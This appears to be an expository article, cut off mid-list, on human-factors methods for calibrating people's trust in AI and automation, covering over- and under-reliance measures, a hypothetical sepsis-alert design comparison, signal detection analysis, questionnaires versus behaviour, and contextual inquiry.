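# Human factors methods for calibrating trust in AI systems

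## What calibrated trust in an AI system means

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust an automated system and what the system can do. The term also covers improving that match. Psychologists and engineers first studied the problem in industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, and researchers now study it in software that reads medical images, answers clinical questions or steers cars. When the match is poor, people follow bad advice or reject good advice, and both have led to deaths.

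In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car was doing 62 miles an hour when it passed a stop sign and flashing lights, ran off the end of the road at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million*. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman and badly injured her companion. "I trusted the technology too much," McGee testified, as WLRN (2025) reported. A jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla denied that Autopilot was to blame at all, and said in a statement printed in Local 10's *Miami federal jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025) that no car from 2019 or since would have prevented the crash. Legal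 responsibility is a separate question, but McGee's testimony makes it fairly clear that he trusted the car to watch a road it could not handle.

The opposite failure occurred over Überlingen, Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at the same height. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates its instructions so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". An air traffic controller, alone on duty, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS issued an instruction to climb. The copilot pointed this out twice, and a superior answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev descended, and so did the DHL aircraft, whose crew followed their own TCAS. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first "climb" instruction, killing all 71 people aboard. *Tupolev TU154M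 and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, gives this timeline. TCAS is conventional automation with fixed rules, like most of the systems on which researchers built the theory of trust.

### Trust and reliance

The Tupolev's crew may not have distrusted TCAS. Their operations manual ranked the controller's instructions above the system's, and according to the FAA study, the investigators concluded that both crews were following the procedures they had learned. What people think of a system can therefore differ from what they do with it. Human factors researchers call the attitude trust and the behavior reliance.

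Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. This closely follows the definition in Lee and See's (2004) *Trust in Automation*, which reviewed research on trust between people and trust in machines. Reliance is the act of following, checking or rejecting the system's output. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about the system shape trust, which leads to an intention and then an action. An operator who trusts an aid may still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves.

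People may also accept advice that they trust less. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, judged AI advice on short written cases. Their average trust was lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones. The advice may have sounded plausible or been hard to check. A questionnaire about trust would not have shown how often they accepted wrong advice.

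Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, separate two things at the start of the chain, the cues that a system gives about its trustworthiness and the user's perception of those cues, since a designer controls only the cues. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, keep Lee and See's definition of trust. They note a view that people merely rely on objects, because a broken object does not leave anyone feeling betrayed, but answer that users often treat automated systems as if they were people.

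Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its output when it is right. Older papers call these misuse and disuse. The same group of people can show both. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer and sources. In 48 decisions the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. In 171 decisions the physician was initially wrong and the model was right, and in 61 of these the physician did not accept the model's correction. Average accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so that figure alone would not show either kind of error.

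### What trust rests on and how to judge it

Lee and See hold that people base their trust in a system on information about its performance (what it does, and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its makers built it). Suppose a forager uses a phone app that names mushrooms from photographs. She knows about its performance because she has checked a hundred of its answers against an expert's and found ninety correct. She knows about its process because she has learned that it works from a picture of the cap and has no information about the gills or the smell. She knows about its purpose because she has read that its makers meant it for nature diaries, not for identifying food.

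Each kind of information fills gaps in the others. A forager can infer little about an app's accuracy on a rare species from its good record on common ones, but if she knows that it works without images of the gills, she can predict where it is likely to fail. Lee and See interpret the evidence as showing that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile. Purpose was at issue in the Key Largo trial, where WLRN reported that the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on smaller roads for which it had not designed the system. A driver who knows only that the car has steered well on the motorway has performance information but doesn't know which roads the system was designed for.

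However, giving users more information does not reliably help. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which users who could see more of a model's workings became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

How good is the resulting trust? Lee and See judge it in three ways.

In the narrow sense, calibration is how well a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. Suppose a forager uses an app to identify edible wild food, and the app is right nine times in ten. If she expects about that accuracy, her trust is calibrated. If she cooks whatever the app calls edible, she overtrusts it, and if she deletes it after one mistake, she probably trusts it too little.

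Resolution is how much trust changes as capability changes. Suppose a mushroom identification app is right 98% of the time on large, distinctive species and 60% of the time on small brown ones. If a forager's trust barely drops when she photographs a small brown mushroom, her trust has poor resolution. It could be correct on average and still be too low for the distinctive species and too high for the small brown ones, where a mistake might poison her.

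Specificity is whether a person trusts the right functions of a system at the right times. A forager with good functional specificity trusts the app to name a genus but ignores its advice on edibility. With good temporal specificity, she trusts it with a sharp photograph taken at noon but stops using it at dusk.

Several experiments that Lee and See collected are relevant to designers who want to help users calibrate their trust. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was only partly reliable calibrated their trust better and divided their attention sensibly between the prediction and the raw data. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, presumably because people can work around an error they can foresee. Appearance also affects trust, often for no good reason. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly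 when it came with detailed pictures, and readers found a research article more trustworthy when it appeared with a formal photograph of its author than with an informal one.

Wischnewski and colleagues found 96 publications that tried to calibrate people's trust and compared that trust with what the system could do. All the studies took place online or in laboratories, which leaves a large gap in the evidence about trust in the field. Lee and See's categories are best treated as a good list of things to look for, because less is known about how strongly each one operates in a busy workplace.

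### Calibrated users and calibrated models

Machine learning researchers use "calibration" differently. Many models attach a confidence score to each output, and the scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are correct. For example, about 80% of the outputs marked 80% should be correct. This is a property of the model and doesn't depend on whether anyone sees the scores.

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated when a user's trust in it is not, and vice versa. If the mushroom app computes excellent confidence scores but shows only the name of the species, the forager trusts a 55% guess as much as a 98% identification. If an app instead prints "99% sure" under every picture, its scores are worthless, but her trust in it can still become well calibrated. After two seasons of checking, she knows that it is dependable for chanterelles and hopeless for small brown species,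 and she acts accordingly.

A signal that is informative overall can still mislead users in individual cases. The nearest evidence in Chanda and colleagues' study concerns citations rather than confidence scores. The model was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians rating them found that at least one cited source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. In 48 decisions, however, the physician had initially been right and the model wrong. Physicians who thought a citation supported the wrong answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 of these decisions, compared with 2 of 25 where they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the physicians supplied the ratings themselves, so those already doubting their answer may have been readier to find the citation convincing.

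Confidence scores are also only one of several influences on trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, lists them alongside the quality of explanations, feedback on the system's performance and how well its output fits clinical reasoning.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Automation bias and complacency explain much over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Complacency is the failure to monitor the automation often enough, or at all. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated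 navigation malfunctioned, and ran aground without the crew stepping in.

Automation bias can be very strong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had simulated the AI and made it err often, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put the frequency of automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7% and concluded that it was not the main bias. Time pressure did not make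 automation bias more frequent in that study, but it seemed to make it more severe.

Under-reliance on AI also does harm, sometimes more than over-reliance. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI on 499 assessments. They were right 95.9% of the time in the 395 cases where they then accepted its diagnosis, and 31.7% of the time in the 104 where they rejected it. Some of those rejections must have been correct, and in others both the clinicians and the AI may have been wrong, but these clinicians would probably have done better by accepting the AI's diagnosis more often.

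Where a system is much better than its users, raising trust across the board can improve the average result. But it also makes users less likely to resist the system's errors, and that resistance is usually the reason for keeping a person involved. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians accepted 77% of correct corrections when they saw a supporting citation and 34% when they did not. They were also more likely to give in to wrong answers when they saw one. Lee and See advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." Following that advice means helping people tell good output from bad, which is harder than making a product look reliable.

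### Human factors and its four methods

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the discipline that fits equipment, tasks and workplaces to people's abilities and limits. It took shape around the Second World War, when psychologists traced some apparent pilot errors to cockpit controls that were easy to confuse. Human factors specialists still look first at the display, the task and the training when competent people keep trusting a system too much or too little. They calibrate trust with four of the discipline's methods, used in sequence.

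Contextual inquiry means observing and questioning people at their workplace while they do their real work. Karen Holtzblatt and colleagues developed it at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in the late 1980s, borrowing from anthropologists' fieldwork. Researchers use it to learn how the work is done now and where an AI's output would enter it, and to list the decisions that deserve closer study in the next step.

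Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for identifying the cues, judgements and strategies behind skilled work. It grew out of an older form of task analysis, rooted in time-and-motion studies, that broke jobs into steps and was of little use for jobs that consisted mainly of watching and deciding. Researchers use it to learn how experts know that something is wrong, including a piece of advice. Designers use it to identify the cues that an interface should keep in view.

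Iterative prototyping means repeatedly building, trying out and changing prototypes, which are partial or simulated versions of a system. John Gould and Clayton Lewis of IBM made an influential case for it in 1985, arguing that designers should measure how people use early versions and expect to revise them. To calibrate trust, designers use it to find out which design helps users tell right outputs from wrong ones, and to arrive at a version settled enough for a formal test.

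In usability testing, intended users attempt realistic tasks while observers record what they do. The method grew out of human factors psychologists' laboratory experiments, and computer companies made it a regular part of product development in the 1980s. Testers of an AI system need to find out whether users catch its errors and still accept its good advice, so they deliberately include wrong outputs among the right ones. Designers use the results to fix particular faults, and operators later use them as a baseline for checking trust in daily use.

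## Choosing a measure of calibration

Designers have to decide how they will measure calibration before they design anything. Different measures can favor different designs, so designers who choose a measure afterwards may unintentionally pick one that favors their own. Some measures also need data that can't be recovered later. To find out whether an AI changed a doctor's mind, for example, researchers have to record the doctor's opinion before showing the AI's answer. Wischnewski and colleagues concluded from their survey that researchers' measures of calibration often limited what they could learn about the interventions they were testing.

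Most behavioral measures start from four possible outcomes. The advice is right or wrong, and the user follows or rejects it.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

To fill in this table, designers need to know the right answer for every case. They also need enough cases in which the AI is wrong, which usually means planting errors. If they count only how often people follow the advice, they add good and bad reliance together.

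### A sepsis alert with two designs

To illustrate these measures, suppose a hospital is developing an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as a fast pulse or a fever, have many other causes. The software reads each ward patient's vital signs and blood results and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient is developing sepsis. Nurses and doctors see the answer and then decide for themselves.

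The designers collect 200 past cases with known patient outcomes. The alert is right in 160 of them, an accuracy of 80%. One group of clinicians works through the cases using screen design A, and a comparable group uses design B. Because the answer is always yes or no, rejecting a wrong output leads to the right answer, and rejecting a right output leads to the wrong one.

| | Design A | Design B |
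|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, of 160 | 144 | 136 |
| Wrong outputs followed, of 40 | 24 | 12 |
| Acceptance (all outputs followed ÷ 200) | 84% | 74% |
| Over-reliance (wrong outputs followed ÷ 40) | 60% | 30% |
| Under-reliance (right outputs rejected ÷ 160) | 10% | 15% |
| Team score (correct final answers ÷ 200) | 80% | 82% |
| Sensitivity (explained below) | 1.03 | 1.56 |

In Lee and See's terms, trust in design A is about right on average but has poor resolution. Clinicians follow 84% of the outputs of a system that is right 80% of the time, so the design scores well on acceptance. However, they follow 24 of the 40 wrong outputs and reject 16 right ones. Together, the clinicians and the alert get 160 cases right, the same number the hospital would have got right by acting on every output.

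With design B, acceptance falls to 74%. Staff catch 12 more of the alert's errors but also reject 8 more of its correct outputs, so the net gain is only 4 cases, or two percentage points. A manager who looked only at the acceptance rate might wrongly conclude that staff trusted the alert too little.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a clinician follows a wrong "no" or rejects a right "yes", a patient with sepsis goes untreated. If a clinician follows a wrong "yes", a patient gets unneeded antibiotics. The designers should either count these errors separately or weight them, and they should choose any weights before they see results.

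*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes a formula that can include such weights. Its "trust calibration distance" is the total reward that the best decision in every case would have earned, minus the reward that people and the AI earned together. With one point per correct answer, the distance is 40 for design A and 36 for design B. A hospital that considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm can change the points to reflect that. Because a single total does not show whether the loss came from over-reliance or under-reliance, it works better as a supplement to the four-way table than as a replacement. Henrique and Santos also note that the field has no definitive, objective measure of calibration.

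Designers of an alert can easily forget to count the "no" outputs, because on a ward a "no" usually means that nothing happens. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, whether or not they know how many cases the system misses. For example, a low-risk score from a sepsis system may lead staff to recheck a patient's vital signs less often. If the patient then deteriorates, the incident report will record that a clinician missed sepsis and probably won't mention the software. Karraz and Shahin have not yet tested this theoretical proposal, but it is plausible enough that the 40 wrong outputs should include patients with sepsis for whom no alert appeared.

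### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

Over-reliance fell by half between design A and design B, while under-reliance rose. Neither rate alone is enough to tell whether design B helped clinicians recognize the alert's errors or just made them warier of it in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s to describe how observers detect faint signals in noise, offers a way to combine the two rates.

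The theory assumes that every output leaves the clinician with some impression of how sound it is. Right outputs seem sounder on average than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, each spread out in a bell curve. The clinician follows any output that seems sounder than some personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations:

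d′ = z(share of right outputs followed) − z(share of wrong outputs followed)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With design A, clinicians follow 90% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, so d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. With design B, the figures are 85% and 30%, so d′ = 1.04 − (−0.52) = 1.56.

A sensitivity of 0 means that people can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. If a clinician saw one right output and one wrong output, both picked at random, the right one would seem sounder about 77% of the time at a sensitivity of 1.03 and about 87% of the time at 1.56. Design B has therefore made the errors easier to see.

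By contrast, a design that only made people warier could reduce over-reliance and still lower the team score. Suppose design A had a banner warning that the alert can make mistakes, and over-reliance fell to 30% while sensitivity stayed at 1.03. Clinicians would then follow only about 69% of the right outputs, and the team score would drop from 80% to about 69%. Someone who tracked only over-reliance would miss this drop and consider the banner a success.

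A design can seem to improve people's judgement when it has only made them more willing to follow advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably by whether it was right or wrong. The gain probably came from people following a mostly correct system slightly more often.

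The formula for sensitivity breaks down if people follow all or none of the outputs in a category, because z is then infinite, so analysts have to apply a small correction. Pooling a whole ward's decisions can hide the difference between a nurse who catches nearly everything and one who catches nothing. The formula also assumes that people's impressions follow bell curves, which may not be true. Sensitivity is still a good way to compare two designs on the same cases, but designers should report it with the raw counts.

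### What the user thought before the advice

The four-way table also cannot distinguish reliance on the AI from agreement with it. If a nurse has already decided that a patient has sepsis and the alert then shows "yes", the table records that she followed the alert, although it may not have influenced her. Agreement is evidence of reliance only when the user would otherwise have answered differently.

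*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore has people answer each case, shows them the advice, and then lets them change their answer. It sets aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and computes two ratios from the rest.

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the user was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the user switched to the right answer.
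- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the user was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the user kept the right answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a user who always knew when to switch answers would score 1 on each. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues recorded first answers, so its counts give both ratios, 0.64 for relative AI reliance and 0.65 for relative self-reliance.

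Clinicians' first answers could considerably change the assessment of design A. Suppose that, of the 144 right outputs they followed, 120 matched their first answers and 24 corrected a mistake. They rejected the other 16 right outputs and kept their wrong answers. Relative AI reliance is then 24 out of 40, or 60%.

Clinicians rejected 16 of the 40 wrong outputs, keeping their own right answers, and followed the other 24, so over-reliance is 60%. Relative self-reliance also depends on what the clinicians had decided before they saw those 24 outputs. If they had already made the same mistake in 16 cases and gave up a right answer in 8, it is 16 out of 24, or 67%. If they had already made the same mistake in only 4 and gave up a right answer in 20, it is 16 out of 36, or 44%. The distinction matters because clinicians who make the same mistakes as the alert need help recognizing sepsis, while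 those who abandon right answers need help keeping to their own judgment when the alert is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews with advice from a machine learning model, and the reviews were chosen so that the advice was right exactly half the time. For about half the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Highlighting therefore seems to have helped people accept correct advice without making them noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. Average trust ratings were 4.45 and 4.40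 on a seven-point scale, so highlighting would have appeared to have no effect if trust ratings had been the only measure.

The two groups' final accuracy in that experiment was 53.9% and 56.3%, not significantly better than what people achieved alone. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Neither group met that standard. Design A also fails it, because the team score equals the alert's 80%. Design B passes if clinicians working alone would score below 82%.

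Recording a first answer is now common in research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used behavior to measure whether reliance was appropriate, and 20 of them recorded one. Researchers agreed less about what to compute. Ten studies used over-reliance and under-reliance as defined in the four-way table, ten used the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that classifies all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight how often they switched, but as Raees and Papangelis point out, neither figure shows whether agreeing or switching was right.

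However, the procedure changes the task. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied on an AI less often when they had to commit to their own judgement before seeing its recommendation. A test that records first answers may therefore make the sepsis alert look safer than it will be on a ward where the alert comes first. Designers can check for this by having some clinicians see the alert first, as they would on the ward.

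The ideal amount of over-reliance can be above zero. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If the clinicians had no way to tell the alert's wrong outputs from its right ones, and the alert was more accurate than they were, their best policy would be to follow it every time. They would score 80%, with 100% over-reliance. To set a realistic target, designers have to find out whether clinicians have information that the software lacks, such as a patient's color or a relative's remark that he "isn't himself".

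### Questionnaires and behavior

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than building 200 cases with known answers. The most common instrument in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey was the Trust in Automation Scale, which 16 of the 96 papers used. Respondents rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of how competently people use AI, reports that McGrath and colleagues validated the scale for current AI applications and produced a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers varied the system's trustworthiness, and scores on the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system.

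Questionnaire scores are also somewhat related to behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often. The correlation was moderate (0.425), with the scores accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

Stated opinion and behavior can also diverge completely. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 128 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The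 fifth conversation covered a question the student had felt unsure about, and the model always argued against the student's answer. The students never learned which answers were correct.

In that last conversation, students adopted the assistant's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right before, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong. When they rated how often the assistant had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.0 for the assistant that was always right and 4.0 for each of the others. The students had noticed some difference in accuracy, and the ratings alone would have suggested that they were starting to calibrate their trust, but they adopted answers at nearly the same rate in all three cases.

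Students lose little by giving way on a question they are unsure about, so this result might exaggerate the problem. To address that, Jones and colleagues ran a later experiment in which the last conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, students gave up the right answer 48% of the time when the model had always been wrong and 38% of the time when it had been right until then. The difference was not statistically significant.

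When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, their ratings matched their behavior more closely. In an experiment with 123 students, they sided with the model in the last conversation in 95%, 80% and 61% of cases, and the corresponding error ratings were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. Even with feedback, then, students sided 61% of the time with a model that had been wrong four times in a row. A questionnaire may be a better guide to reliance where people soon find out whether the advice was right. On a hospital ward they often don't, because a patient who receives antibiotics and recovers may or may not have had sepsis.

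Other studies also found gaps between people's stated trust in AI and their reliance on it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, including one by Klingbeil and colleagues that exposed people to AI errors and measured both trust and reliance. Both fell, but reliance fell less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on it heavily, apparently because they found it socially easier to consult than a human expert.

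Behavior is also an imperfect measure of trust. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could check each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid. The researchers worked out the ideal number to delegate and counted anything above it as overtrust. But a participant may delegate just to save effort. Only 18 of the 96 papers measured calibration this way, by comparing behavior with an ideal.

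Most of the papers compared groups instead. Researchers took it as evidence of calibration if people who used a reliable system reported more trust than people who used an unreliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this comparison is only relative, since people might trust an 80% accurate alert more than a 60% accurate one and still trust both far too much. Some other papers calculated how closely trust rises and falls with reliability, but a user who overreacts to every change can also produce a high correlation. Only two of the 96 papers were medical. Many medical studies didn't qualify because they aimed to raise trust regardless of what the system could do.

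An absolute measure of the gap between trust and capability would avoid the problem with group comparisons, but it needs a sound figure for capability. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that continuously estimates both the user's trust and its own trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats the difference as miscalibration. The researchers tested it with 15 people on hiring, financial and legal tasks. When they deliberately made the chatbot's answers worse, the estimate of the user's trust stayed the same in 16 of 25 cases. The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge benchmark, so the program classified every participant as trusting it too little before the first exchange. The hospital could make a similar mistake if it compared its staff's trust with the accuracy in a vendor's brochure instead of the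 accuracy on its own wards.

For the sepsis alert, it makes sense to use over-reliance and under-reliance as the main measures, compare designs by sensitivity, and record first answers in at least part of the testing. A short questionnaire can also help explain the behavior. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* shows that collecting both trust ratings and behavior is practical. In that study, 68 clinicians judged 21 written cases each, and the researchers recorded a three-item trust score alongside each decision to accept or reject. If the ratings rise while over-reliance stays at 60%, the alert has become more popular but is no safer. Designers can use the same measures after launch, when trust may change over months.

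### Is calibration too narrow a goal?

All these measures treat a decision as a choice between following advice and rejecting it. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this leaves out most of what makes decisions difficult. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left-hand path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The four-way table would record this as appropriate reliance. But the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced, and the tool's recommendation did not help determine whether any of these would have been wiser.

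Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small-world problems, where the options and their possible consequences are known or knowable, and large-world problems, where they are not and people may still be working out what they want. Calibration assumes a small world, in which there is a correct answer, the standard for judging it doesn't change, and everyone has already agreed on the question. Benk and Sokol say that researchers have applied the idea, first used in industrial control rooms, to medicine, law and personal advice without checking whether those assumptions still hold. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people structure the problem and choose a strategy, as well as pick an option.

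The objection applies to the ward too. If the alert correctly shows "yes" for a patient near the end of life who has declined intensive treatment, and a doctor follows it and starts the full treatment for sepsis, the table records a success. Staff may also dispute something more basic than a single output, such as the software's definition of sepsis or whether it should raise an alarm about patients who are already on antibiotics. The table has no category for such disagreements, so it counts a nurse who rejects a correct output for one of these reasons as a case of under-reliance.

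Better mathematics alone doesn't seem to be enough to measure calibration. Guo and colleagues define reliance using statistical decision theory, with a known value for each outcome and an ideal decision-maker as the benchmark. Benk and Sokol seem right that this framework works only once someone has settled what the problem is, and that settling that is the hard part.

A better reply is that large decisions often contain small ones that people can check. How to care for a frail patient may be an open question, but doctors can usually establish afterwards whether she was developing sepsis, even if they disagree about borderline cases. If clinicians follow 60% of the alert's wrong outputs, patients will be harmed, however thoughtfully the staff discuss their goals. It is also hard to judge people's reasoning without ever looking at results. Benk and Sokol acknowledge this, noting that most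 people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, however sound the process behind it. They also accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but object to using it as a general-purpose standard.

This defense covers the sepsis alert, but not every use of AI. If a doctor asks a chatbot whether a patient would be happier at home than in a nursing home, there may be no correct answer to score the advice against, so researchers would have to invent one to measure calibration. Even for the alert, the figures apply only to the yes-or-no question that the software answers. To learn whether that is the question the staff need answered, the designers must watch them work and talk to them.

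## Observing the work with contextual inquiry

People leave a lot out when they describe their own work. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey and interview study in acute care, a nurse said, "I only trust AI 50%. I still go through the reasoning myself." That may well be true, but a designer would also want to know how long the reasoning takes, what the nurse looks at, and whether the nurse still does it at four in the morning with three patients waiting. To find out, someone has to watch the work on the ward and ask about things as they happen.

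Beyer and Holtzblatt (1999), in *Contextual Design*, attribute these omissions to habit, as people who have done the work many times struggle to say what they do and why. Holtzblatt and Beyer (2016), in *Principles of Contextual Inquiry*, give the example of a doctor who read journals outside his specialty and said he chose articles by scanning the titles. When the interviewer asked him to show how he did it, he used criteria he hadn't mentioned, picking one article because it covered a new use for a drug he prescribed and another because it involved a device he often used.

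### The four principles

Holtzblatt and Beyer compare the observer to an apprentice, who learns a craft by watching a master and asking questions. But a designer wants to change the work rather than take it up, so Holtzblatt and Beyer add four principles.

Context means going where the work happens and collecting particular instances of it. When someone starts to generalize, with phrases like "we usually", the observer asks when it last happened and whether they can show it. If the event is over, the two go through it step by step, using the forms or messages it left behind. Asking "What would you do next?" forces people to make something up. In a study of trust, "What did you do about the last alarm?" is therefore a better question than "Do you trust the alarms?"

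Partnership means that the observer and the worker investigate the work together. The observer watches until something is puzzling, interrupts to discuss it, and then lets the work resume. Holtzblatt and Beyer warn observers against reading out a questionnaire, behaving like a polite guest or acting as the technical expert. Acting as the expert is a particular hazard with AI, because an observer who explains how the model works changes what the nurse believes about it and can no longer see how she uses it without that explanation.

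Interpretation means working out why someone did something and checking the answer with them. Holtzblatt and Beyer describe a partner in an accounting firm who researched a client's question herself before handing it to her staff. She might have distrusted them, found the question harder than expected, or just been curious, and each reason would call for different software. She turned out to be curious. Similarly, a nurse who opens a patient's chart after an alert may be checking the alert or looking for the doctor's phone number, and the computer would log the same action either way.

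Holtzblatt and Beyer think researchers can suggest an interpretation without leading people to agree with it, because people in the middle of a task resist a description that doesn't fit. Their evidence is anecdotal, such as the salesman who corrected "traveling office" to "traveling desk". Their argument is less reassuring when people have a reason to agree. For example, a junior nurse might accept "So you always check the blood results first" because she knows she is supposed to.

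Focus means agreeing beforehand on what the team needs to learn, while still watching for the unexpected. Observers notice what they already know about. Holtzblatt and Beyer imagine three interviewers visiting the same homeowner to ask about her entertainment system. One notices how she has arranged the room, another the brand of the speakers, and the third how she manages to hear music elsewhere in the house. They advise observers to ask more questions whenever they feel surprised or catch themselves nodding. A data scientist who nods when a doctor complains about useless alarms may assume the alarms are false, although the doctor means they are correct but come too late.

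### Planning and running the visits

Beyer and Holtzblatt recommend visiting four to six people to study one part of an existing system, and 15 to 20 for a new product. These numbers are rules of thumb from consulting work. A sepsis alert used by several professions on day and night shifts is closer to the second case. Beyer and Holtzblatt also want developers and managers to make some of the visits, because showing colleagues a problem is easier than persuading them it exists.

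The sites should differ in ways that could affect the AI or its users. In a comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs taken in primary care were too poor to grade, against 14.5% in specialty clinics. The specialty clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. Designers who visited only the specialty clinics would have badly underestimated how many photographs could not be graded. The timing of visits also matters. Before the Überlingen collision, managers at the Zurich control center had long tolerated one of the two night controllers leaving to rest, and an observer who came only by day would not have seen this.

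A visit lasts 90 minutes to two hours, with one observer and one worker, and Holtzblatt and Beyer divide it into four parts.

1. For the first 15 to 20 minutes, the observer explains the purpose, promises confidentiality, asks permission for any recording and gets an overview of the person's work.
2. The observer then takes about 30 seconds to explain the new rules: the person will get on with the job, the observer will watch and interrupt, and the person can say when it's a bad moment. Without this step, the whole visit may turn into an ordinary interview.
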